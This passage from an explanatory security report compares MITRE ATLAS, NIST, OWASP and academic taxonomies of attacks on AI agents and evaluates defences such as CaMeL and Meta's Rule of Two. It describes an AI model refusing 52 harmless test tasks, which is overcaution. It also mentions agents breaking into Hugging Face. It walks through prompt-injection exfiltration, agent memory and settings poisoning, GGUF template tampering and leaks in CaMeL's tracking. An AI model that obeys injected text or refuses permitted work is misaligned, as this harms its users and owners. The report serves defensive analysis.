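Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. The July 2026 file has 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, increases of 53% and 67% in ten months. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports 84 techniques in the November 2025 version, so about half of the new techniques were added in the first two months. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* reports about 101 techniques and 57 case studies for the May 2026 release.

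These totals depend as much on how MITRE edits the catalogue as on what attackers invent. Technique numbers now run from T0000 to T0115, but 15 of the 116 are not in use, so the catalogue loses entries as well as gaining them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so any count soon goes out of date.

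Many of the new entries concern agents:

- Memory. AI Agent Context Poisoning has one sub-technique for an agent's saved memory and another for a long conversation thread. Rehberger's false memory in Gemini would fall under the first.
- Settings. An attacker may read an agent's configuration to learn which tools it has, take passwords from it, or change it so that the agent keeps misbehaving. The planted files in the Downloads folder led Codex to change its own settings.
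- Tools. MITRE now has entries for poisoned tools and for rug pulls, which can also involve software packages.
- Browsing. In AI Agent Clickbait, a web page lures an agent into clicking a button or copying and running malicious code.
- Communication. AI Service API describes attackers who send orders to compromised machines through a legitimate AI service. The example is SesameOp, a backdoor that used OpenAI's Assistants API, so its traffic looked like normal use of the service.

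The sub-technique Modify Prompt Construction Logic, from July 2026, covers an attack through model files that looked safe. A GGUF file can contain a template that determines how software assembles the text for the model. An attacker who edits the template can insert hidden instructions into every request without changing the model's parameters or running any code on the user's machine. A check for dangerous function calls would not detect the edit. MITRE rates the sub-technique Demonstrated.

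### OpenClaw's exposed control interfaces

In February 2026, MITRE published an investigation of incidents involving OpenClaw, the personal assistant agent whose marketplace contained malicious skills. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team matched the events in each incident to ATLAS entries and diagrammed the sequence of each attack to identify the "chokepoint" techniques on which adversaries rely.

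One problem was OpenClaw's control interface, a web page where the owner can read the agent's conversations, change its settings and type commands. In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of these pages on the public internet, and some required no password. OpenClaw trusted connections from the machine it ran on. Some owners had put a proxy (a program that receives outside requests and passes them along) on that machine, so OpenClaw treated every visitor as a local user.

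An attacker who looked for such pages could proceed as follows. The steps correspond to these entries in the July 2026 file:

| Step | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan the internet for control pages | Reconnaissance | Active Scanning (T0006) |
| 2. Open a page that has no password | Initial Access | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T0049) |
| 3. Read the settings to see what the agent can do | Discovery | Discover AI Agent Configuration (T0084) |
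| 4. Copy the API keys in the settings | Credential Access | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (T0083) |
| 5. Have the agent fetch private messages | Collection | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (T0085.001) |
| 6. Type a command for the agent to run on the owner's machine | Execution | AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053) |

In the first four steps, the attacker doesn't have to mislead a model. In the last two, the agent follows instructions from someone the software has identified as its owner. Training the model to resist prompt injection would therefore have helped little. A password on the page would have stopped everything after step 1.

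The mapping is more useful when a defender compares it with other attacks. A malicious skill can also lead to step 6, as can a malicious link if the agent accepts connections from any website the owner visits. ATLAS describes the link attack under a different technique. These attacks start differently, but all end with the agent's tools doing something harmful. Adding a password blocks only one of them, while limiting what the agent can run also reduces the damage from the others.

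A defender can also look up which mitigations MITRE links to each step. Segmentation of AI Agent Components means isolating an agent's tools and data sources from one another, for example by running code in a sandbox. MITRE links it to steps 1, 5 and 6 but not to step 4, because a key the attacker has copied works from anywhere. The owner therefore needs another measure for that step, such as storing the keys outside the agent's settings and replacing them after a break-in.

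The security team can also use the table as a list of things to test. It can scan its own network for control pages, try to open them, and check whether anyone notices when an agent reads its stored keys. MITRE recommends keeping logs of an agent's tool use and data access, which would show steps 5 and 6. But if the attacker uses the stolen keys from another computer, only the service that issued them will have a record.

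A link between a mitigation and a technique doesn't show how well the mitigation works, so a company with a defence for every row of the table may still have six weak defences. After studying 144 detection rules for Windows, Sundar's research centre at MITRE similarly warned that an ATT&CK mapping alone doesn't show how good a rule is.

### Research demonstrations and vendors' contributions

Critics object that much of ATLAS comes from research demonstrations rather than crimes. MITRE labels each case study as either an exercise or an incident, though CyberDefenders refers to all 57 as "real case studies". The first two are exercises in which Palo Alto Networks researchers evaded detection models, including their own company's. The third is an incident in which someone sent many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal. The copies counted as the same family even though some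 could no longer run.

The maturity field largely resolves this objection, and Cunningham and Dotter describe a website filter for selecting techniques by maturity level. Leaving out research demonstrations would delay warnings about new attacks. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection in 2023, well before researchers found it in use against systems that review advertisements. But a team with little time should probably start with the Realized entries, since criminals have already found those techniques worth the effort.

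Security companies also contribute entries, and they have a commercial interest in what the catalogue contains. Zenity, which sells security products for agents, helped develop the agent techniques of September 2025. In an article, it also takes credit for five techniques in the first update of 2026 and for the SesameOp case study. It tells security leaders in the same article that alignment with frameworks such as ATLAS is becoming a sign of quality when they choose a product, so a vendor can help write the list that customers later use to judge its products.

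This is a reason to check the evidence behind an entry, but not to dismiss the entry. SesameOp was a real backdoor, and vendors often see attacks before anyone else does. Cunningham and Dotter also name 16 organisations, including banks and a hospital company as well as security firms, that took part in the project behind more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. Banks buy security products, so they have less reason than vendors to exaggerate a threat. The catalogue can still be biased in a subtler way, because it will miss attacks that no contributor looks for.

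### Frequency and severity

ATLAS has no field for how often attackers use a technique or how much damage it does. A technique that one criminal tried once can be labelled Realized, and so can one that thousands use every day. The number of techniques under a tactic doesn't measure either. Defense Evasion has 15 techniques and Lateral Movement has three, but that doesn't mean evasion is five times as common.

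It would be hard to give a technique a single severity rating. AI Agent Tool Invocation is a minor problem if the agent can only read a public calendar, but a serious one if it can send payroll files. In a July 2026 entry on red teams, MITRE tells testers to rank possible attacks by likelihood and severity for their own system. Testers can usually estimate severity from the agent's permissions, but few companies have seen enough attacks to estimate likelihood.

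The lack of frequency data is therefore the more serious gap. Anthropic's *attack navigator* shows what such data could look like. The company took 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and matched their activity to entries in ATT&CK. But the account holders were using Claude to attack others, and Anthropic chose accounts it had enough detail on, so the results don't measure how often attackers target AI systems. A similar count for ATLAS would need reports from victims, and some thefts through an assistant leave nothing unusual for them to report.

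### Lateral movement and systems of several agents

In March 2026, a critique claimed that ATLAS leaves out lateral movement and command and control. This was already wrong. According to the creation dates in the July file, MITRE created the Command and Control entry in April 2024 and the Lateral Movement entry in October 2025. The claim would have been half right in September 2025, when the catalogue's 15 tactics included Command and Control but not Lateral Movement.

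A better criticism is that ATLAS covers little about attacks that pass from one agent to another. The three techniques under Lateral Movement are phishing, the use of stolen tokens and similar credentials, and AI Agent Tool Invocation. If the office's mail agent calls the payments agent as a tool and passes it a stranger's request, an analyst could record this as tool invocation. But the record would omit that the request looked internal when it reached the payments agent.

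Protocol pivoting is equally hard to record. An analyst can enter the initial prompt injection and the final harmful tool call, but none of the three techniques covers the switch between protocols. Two companies could file the same attack under different techniques and fail to notice the match.

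## The NIST, OWASP and research taxonomies

ATLAS describes what an attacker does, step by step. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and means, and OWASP publishes two lists of ten risks each. The same attack has different labels across these sources because the publishers designed them for different purposes.

### The five dimensions of NIST's 2025 taxonomy

The latest final edition, AI 100-2 E2025, dates from March 2025. In it, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions:

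- System type. The target is either predictive or generative AI.
- Life-cycle stage. The attack takes place while the developer trains the model or after its release.
- Goal. The attacker wants to damage availability, integrity or privacy, or to misuse a generative model.
- Capabilities. For predictive systems, the taxonomy considers control over training data, the labels on that data, the model's parameters, its source code and the inputs to the finished model, as well as the ability to send queries. For generative systems, it considers training data, parameters, queries and outside resources that the model reads.
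- Knowledge. The attack is white-box, grey-box or black-box.

Capabilities are the most practical of the five for a company, since it can work out who has which. In the case of the office assistant:

- A stranger controls the text of an email, which is enough for indirect prompt injection.
- An employee can send queries, and so can try to extract the system prompt.
- A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples controls some training data and could poison it.
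- The supplier of the model controls its parameters and could deliver it with a backdoor.

The company can then set aside any attack that requires a capability no likely attacker has. This works only if the taxonomy's requirements are right, and one of them is too strict. In their chapter on predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs, because the attacker has to plant a trigger and then present it. The file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues tested needs only control of the training data, since an employee can set it off without knowing it.

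### The index and its codes

The 2025 edition has an index that gives each attack a code, which NIST says the January 2024 edition lacked. The index's generative AI half has 20 entries but only 13 different attacks, because one attack can serve several goals. Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) appears under three goals. A malicious email could make an AI assistant replace letters with look-alikes, so that its next request to other software fails (availability). It could also make the assistant misstate a supplier's prices (integrity) or forward confidential mail (privacy).

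The numbering follows no single rule. Indirect prompt injection has the same code under all three goals, while model poisoning has three codes (.011, .026 and .051), one for each heading it appears under. Four of the five main headings are goals, but the fifth, supply chain attacks, is a route of attack. Two codes in the text, .016 and .017, are missing from the index. A June 2025 note on the web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also reports an error on page x, where the index begins. A company that stores these codes in a database should also store the attack names.

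NIST's taxonomy has only one entry for supply chain attacks, model poisoning. It has no code for the theft of LiteLLM's publishing token because NIST leaves conventional attacks to conventional cybersecurity. Its thin coverage of agents is a more serious gap. The 2025 edition gives them a two-paragraph section and no code, and notes that research on their security was still at an early stage.

### The draft of November 2026

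NIST published a draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. Five of the 2025 edition's six authors wrote it. In their abstract, Vassilev and colleagues describe the same hierarchy of machine learning methods, life-cycle stages and attacker goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The main changes concern agents. According to a NIST bulletin, the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and defences against them. It adds a separate index of attacks on agents to the general one, and NIST intends both for citing particular attacks precisely. This may let analysts cite a specific attack on an agent where the 2025 edition has only a general code, such as the one for indirect prompt injection. NIST can still change any entry in response to comments, so until it publishes the final version, incident reports should use the 2025 codes or state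 that a code comes from the draft.

The draft also refers to AI as "SI", for super intelligence. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to use the new term in official documents, and that the term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. The draft's "Agentic SI Attacks Taxonomy" therefore applies to ordinary agents like the office assistant, not only to systems that surpass people.

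The order doesn't require agencies to revise older documents, so the 2025 edition and its successor use different words for the same systems. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards and state laws. The meaning of SI could also change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition.

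### OWASP's 2026 list for language model applications

OWASP (2026) published the current Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. LLM stands for large language model.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Malicious instructions from a user or in content the model reads |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Private data that the system reveals |
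| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Tampered models, data and packages |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Malicious changes to training data or parameters |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Requests that cost the owner far more than the attacker |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False output that people or software act on |
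| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | Leaks of system prompts, tool definitions and other unseen text |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Poisoned or leaky search in stored documents and memory |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Unchecked output that reaches a browser, terminal or other software |

The eighth risk was called System Prompt Leakage in 2025. OWASP broadened it because the context window also contains tool definitions, retrieved policies and other text that users don't normally see. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with the OWASP project, gives an example of the ninth risk: when several customers share a search index, one may be able to infer what is in another's documents even if the login checks work.

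In OWASP's 2026 list, Unbounded Consumption rose four places and Excessive Agency rose three. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells application security products, wrongly calls Excessive Agency's rise the biggest. Improper Output Handling fell furthest, although OWASP widened it to include programs that automatically load images or other outside material named in a model's answer, the weakness behind EchoLeak.

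### How OWASP ranked the risks

Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639, or 86%, had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, the vote has three times the weight of the incidents:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

The practitioners' vote and the ranking based on incidents differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top based on incidents.

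The formula can't have used simple ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, so its weighted average rank would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully matched for sensitive information disclosure, which is second on the list. If it was second in both, its average would be 2, and it would have come first overall. OWASP may have used the size of each risk's vote, which would let a large lead outweigh a low incident count, or it may have adjusted the order afterwards.

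OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard against the attack that few clean examples reach the databases. This is possible, but a count of incidents can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried. The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, so 1,000 successes could mean 100,000 attempts at 1% or 2,000 attempts at 50%.

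Invicti says misinformation has become more dangerous because models now make tool calls and write code for production systems. For example, an engineer may lose hours looking for a flaw that an assistant invented and reported in an urgent ticket. This harm doesn't require an attacker, so although misinformation belongs on a general list of risks, its rise is weak evidence of what adversaries are doing.

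### What vulnerability databases leave out

The count of prompt injections may also be low because public databases usually record flaws in a particular product that its maker can fix. When an agent obeys a malicious instruction file in the Downloads folder, there may be nothing to patch, as Forever Security's researchers argued about Codex and Claude Code. Even a serious attack of this kind may therefore never receive an entry.

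Public records can also list prompt injections as other kinds of flaws. The records for the flaws in Anthropic's Git server, for example, describe errors in its code, although an outsider would have exploited them through prompt injection. Someone who classifies these records by the error in the code will therefore count no prompt injections, even though classifying them by the attacker's route may give three.

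A count of entries also doesn't show how many people an attack harmed. EchoLeak has an entry but no known victims, while a database could record the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, which stole credentials, as a single incident. Coverage is uneven too, because researchers can examine open-source software without permission but rarely see the assistants that companies build for their own staff.

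Most of these biases would lower the count for prompt injection, which supports OWASP's decision to keep it first, separately from the defense effect. They also justify giving the incidents only a quarter of the weight. A larger corpus from the same databases would have the same biases, but reports from victims, including those whose products had no patchable flaw, would reduce them.

### OWASP's ten risks for agents

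OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. Both lists apply to the office assistant. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Code | Risk | Example in the office |
|---|---|---|
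| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | A newsletter changes what the assistant is trying to do |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The assistant uses its mail tool to send out a secret |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | A stranger benefits from the employee's access to files |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The calendar tool's description contains hidden instructions |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Text from an email ends up in a command that runs |
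| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | A false note affects later sessions |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An outsider forges a message to the payments agent |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One agent's error spreads through several others |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing summary leads an employee to approve a fraud |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent acts outside its assigned task |

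Indirect prompt injection has no entry of its own on this list, although it is a common cause of the first risk and can contribute to most of the others. The list is therefore better for thinking about what could happen to an agent than for recording how an attacker got in. Cascading failures and rogue agents, like misinformation, can occur without an attacker.

### Layers, dimensions and protocols

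Academic taxonomies divide attacks by different criteria. Chu's survey, which covers literature up to April 2026, divides them by the layer of the agent they affect, such as its memory, planning or tools. This helps developers decide where to put defences. Attacks that pass through several layers are harder to classify. For example, a malicious email can distort an agent's plan, trigger a tool call and leave a false note in the agent's memory, so an analyst must either choose one layer or record all three.

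A cross-dimensional taxonomy describes each attack along several independent dimensions. NIST's taxonomy for generative systems uses two stages, four goals, four attacker capabilities and three levels of attacker knowledge. That gives 96 combinations, though many make no sense. Researchers can look for untested attacks among the combinations that are plausible but have no known attacks.

The extra detail leads to more disagreement between analysts. If two people agree on each of five dimensions 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they produce identical descriptions only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A taxonomy with many dimensions therefore needs precise definitions.

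MCP-38, by Shen and colleagues, lists 38 categories of threat to systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Because it covers only these systems, it can describe features such as changed tool definitions in more detail than a general scheme. But this scope can separate attacks that work in the same way. An injection in an email is in scope if the office assistant reads mail through an MCP server, but not if the company connects the same mailbox with ordinary function calls, even though the model may read the same words.

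A developer of an MCP server would get the most from MCP-38. The layers are a better starting point for the company with the office assistant, because it has to protect the whole agent, whichever protocols connect its parts.

### One leaked file, eleven labels

Suppose a stranger's email tells the office assistant to find the payroll file and mail it to an outside address. An employee asks for a summary of new mail, and the assistant carries out the stranger's instruction. An analyst could label the attack as follows, with NIST's codes from the 2025 edition:

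| Step | ATLAS | NIST | OWASP LLM list | OWASP agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows the email | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001) | Indirect Prompt Injection (.015) | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
| The assistant opens the payroll file | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (T0085.001) | Compromising Connected Resources (.039) | Excessive Agency | Identity and Privilege Abuse |
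| It mails the file to the stranger | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) | Compromising Connected Resources (.039) | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |

The event has eleven labels, all defensible. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate code .039 with a similar case, an email assistant that forwards messages to an attacker. Their code .036, for attacks in which the model persuades the user to reveal a secret, doesn't apply because the secret came from a file.

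The labels describe different aspects of the event. ATLAS's three techniques describe what the attacker achieved at each step. NIST's first code gives the route, and the second gives the kind of harm. On the LLM list, Prompt Injection describes the cause and Sensitive Information Disclosure the result. Excessive Agency describes a weakness in the company's design, since an assistant that summarises mail does not need the payroll file.

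A small change in the attack affects only some of the labels. If the email told the assistant to delete the file, the first row would stay the same, but NIST's privacy code and OWASP's Sensitive Information Disclosure would no longer apply. If the assistant leaked the data through an image URL, an analyst would add Improper Output Handling.

Incident statistics are hard to interpret when one attack fits several labels. Suppose 90 companies suffer this attack and a database allows one OWASP label for each. If a third of the analysts choose the cause, a third the result and a third the design weakness, the database will show 30 prompt injections, although there were 90. If it allows all three labels, it will contain 270 labels, and each risk will seem to account for a third of the problem. Anyone comparing incident counts therefore needs to know whether the analysts labelled causes or results,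 and how many labels they could use.

### Choosing a scheme

Threat modelling means working out, before an attack, who might attack a system and how. NIST's taxonomy is suited to identifying possible attackers because it starts from what each person can control. The agentic Top 10 is a checklist of what might go wrong, and ATLAS helps the team write out a possible attack step by step. None of the three describes the company's own system, so the team still has to list the assistant's tools, permissions and sources of text.

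ATLAS is the best choice for incident reports because it can record the whole sequence of an attack and its ID numbers are more stable than OWASP's. Excessive Agency was number 8 in an early edition of OWASP's LLM list, number 6 in 2025 and number 3 in 2026, so "LLM03" is ambiguous without a year. An appendix in OWASP's new edition links each risk to fixed versions of ATLAS and eight other schemes. This keeps the links from changing unexpectedly, but they will gradually become outdated because MITRE updates ATLAS every month.

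Reports to the US government may also need to distinguish what an agent was instructed to do from what it wasn't. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* introduced the term "SI control incident" for significant actions by an agent that break its operator's controls and that nobody instructed it to take. The definition excludes actions directed by an adversary, so anything an agent does because of a prompt injection counts as instructed, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out. The payroll theft would therefore be an ordinary security incident. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits the new term better, if no outsider directed them.

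An investigator may not know at first which kind of incident occurred, because the assistant sends the same file to the same address in both. Only the text the model read can show whether a stranger told it to send the file. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* covers a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants. They found that conventional monitoring may miss prompt injection and that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI output varies. They also discussed common reporting formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents. For the office assistant, the company would have to save the full context window along with the tool calls, and protect those records because they contain employees' confidential mail.

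OWASP's LLM list is the only one of these schemes that ranks risks, so a team without its own data can use it to decide what to examine first. But the ranking is for language model applications in general. Unbounded Consumption, for example, is a smaller danger for an internal assistant with a spending limit per employee than for a free public chatbot. The ranking also doesn't reflect how easy a defence is to implement. Improper Output Handling is tenth, but blocking outside images in the office assistant's chat window is easy, so the company should do it early.

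## Defences that cover several attack surfaces

Blocking outside images prevents one kind of data leak through the office assistant's chat window. Other defences work against many attacks, either by making a model harder to mislead (resistance) or by limiting what a misled model can do (containment). Resistance makes the assistant less likely to obey a malicious email, and if it does obey, containment can stop it from sending out the payroll file.

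### Training, filters and adaptive attackers

Developers can make a model more resistant to injection by training it to rank instructions by source. They can also filter or alter its input without changing the model. A classifier can reject text that looks like an injection, or a second model can compare the text with the user's request and delete instructions that don't belong there. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text to help the model tell where it came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) points out that such methods generally depend on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

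Combining defences helps less than multiplying their failure rates would imply. If training leaves 1% of injections effective and a classifier misses 10%, only 0.1% get past both, provided the two fail independently. But an attacker will look for wording that defeats both, so the failures won't be independent.

A static test measures the average success of attacks that someone wrote in advance. In an adaptive test, the attackers know the defence D and keep revising their attack a:

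static result = average of s(a, D) over a fixed list of attacks,

adaptive result = the highest s(a, D) that the attackers can find with their time and money.

Only the attack success rate under adaptive attacks approximates what a determined attacker could achieve. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers had defeated all 12 defences they tested, according to SC Media.

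### What the NIST proof establishes

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) considers attacks through the prompt of a chatbot or agent and assumes the guardrails stay fixed. It first allows prompts of any length, then extends the result to finite context windows.

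The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof.

1. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are finitely many programs of n bits or fewer but infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
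2. Write a search program that goes through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts this statement for some x, and then outputs x. Only the number n itself makes this program longer as n grows, and writing it down takes about log₂ n bits. For a large n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits.
3. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, which would make the statement false. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any x, even though it is often true.

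Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from these steps alone. The unverifiable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without verifying that statement. For example, a guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, though it would also make the system unusable.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a trade-off for guardrails that decide whether a program may run. If the danger depends on what the program does, no guardrail can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones, and most containment works this way.

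Neither result shows how rare successful attacks are, how long an attacker needs to find one or how much damage it would do. Vassilev notes that his proof does not show attackers how to build an attack. NIST's announcement recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating guardrails, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

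Regular updates also change the mathematics. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, suppose that a system has N possible attacks and that testers find each remaining one with a probability of at least ε per round. If every repair works and no later update undoes it, the probability that any attack remains after t rounds is at most

N(1 − ε)^t.

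With a million attacks and ε = 1%, bringing this bound below 5% takes about 1,670 rounds, or more than four and a half years at one round a day. If longer context windows or new tools keep adding attacks, some attack may be open at every moment even if testers eventually repair each one. The assumption that repairs last is also optimistic, since further fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

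### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. A planning model chooses the tool calls but never reads untrusted text, while a reading model processes that text but has no tools. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, adds labels that record where data came from and who may see it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, calls these labels "Sources" and "Readers".

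Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to find a supplier's latest proposal and book a call. With CaMeL, the assistant would work as follows.

1. Plan. The planning model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox, gets a suitable time from the newest proposal and creates a calendar event. It hasn't seen any mail.
2. Reading. An interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the plan. To understand the proposal, it calls the reading model, which returns a value such as "Tuesday, 10:00". The interpreter stores the value without showing it to the planning model.
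3. Data labels. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. If it computes z from x and y, then z has the sources of both, and only people allowed to read both x and y may read z:

   sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y), readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).
4. Policy check. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's rules. For example, it can refuse to send an invitation unless every recipient is among the permitted readers of its contents.

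A malicious email that requests the payroll file fails because the plan has no step that opens that file, and the email cannot add one. The policy check covers attacks in which the email changes a value inside a legitimate plan, such as the recipient's address. Neither the plan nor the policy check protects against a poisoned tool description, because the planning model reads those descriptions as trusted text, so the company still has to review and pin them.

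### CaMeL's results and their cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on an extended version of AgentDojo, which simulates office, bank, messaging and travel environments. They divided the tools among several agents and added a lead agent that delegates work to them. Each agent used CaMeL separately. The policy checks were off, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. The first two columns of results come from 97 tasks without an attack, and the last two from 949 attacked cases per model and setting.

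| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's low scores are partly due to its refusal of 52 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the test with attacks. On the other 45 tasks, CaMeL reduced Fable 5's completion rate from 91.1% to 84.4%.

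CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by 13.4 percentage points, and the test did not show it preventing any attacks. This is weak evidence against CaMeL, because the test used static injections, and adaptive attackers beat every frontier model in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. CaMeL's separation holds regardless of how the attacker words the email, so it should help more against attackers who adapt.

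Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions, but the trend is weak. On a second test, which used industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 5.4 points, while Fable 5 lost 21.4, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completes half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when the policy checks needed for full protection are on. A company that leaves the checks off gets a more useful assistant, but an injection can then change the data in a permitted call.

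### CaMeL's limits and successors

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write its program before any results were available. An ordinary agent can read an email and, if the task turns out to need another file, open it. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already allows for it. It also couldn't complete the steps in a supplier's registration email, because those steps are in the untrusted text. Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation in their 2025 paper on secure designs for agents. In a passage that Willison quotes, they say their designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

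Untrusted text can still affect choices that the plan leaves open. If the plan is to accept a proposal below a certain price and otherwise reject it, a false price can change the decision. The reading model can also return a misleading summary.

Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" if a secret account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when that change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays public and reveals that the balance is high. The other leak comes from a loop that reruns failed programs. Each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret by whether a policy blocks it, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret.

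They therefore built an agent on a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and had a computer check the proof that secrets and untrusted inputs can't bypass the labels. On the banking tasks, the agent completed about as many as CaMeL without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The proof covers how the language tracks data, but a developer can still write a policy that permits something harmful.

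CaMeL's protection also breaks down when several agents work together. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants from a database that contained an injection. The database agent and the lead agent both followed their plans. But the lead agent put the summary into its written request to a messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added an email to the attacker.

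Multi-CaMeL, a successor system from Peters-Gill and colleagues, sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. None of the 949 prewritten attacks run against it with each of the five models succeeded, though their true success rate could still be up to about 0.4%. The task completion rate fell further, to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for GPT-4.1.

A 2026 SC Media article by an author at the security company Sophos says that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or Willison's two-model design. It names Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent among the products without them.

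### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is easier to apply because it needs no new interpreter. An agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something outside itself or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta's rule requires supervision, such as a person's approval. The last property is broader than the matching condition in Willison's account of data theft, which covers only external communication, because it also includes actions such as deleting a file or changing a setting.

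The company could offer its assistant in three modes. In research mode, it searches the web without access to mail or internal files. In internal mode, it edits documents and books rooms but reads only text that employees wrote. In correspondence mode, it reads private and outside mail but can only prepare drafts. Booking a call with the supplier needs all three properties, so the employee has to approve the invitation.

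An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. One that reads untrusted text and changes public web pages could publish false information without access to private data. The modes also have to stay separate. If research mode saves a malicious page as a note and internal mode loads it, internal mode is reading untrusted input.

### Sandboxes, credentials and confirmation

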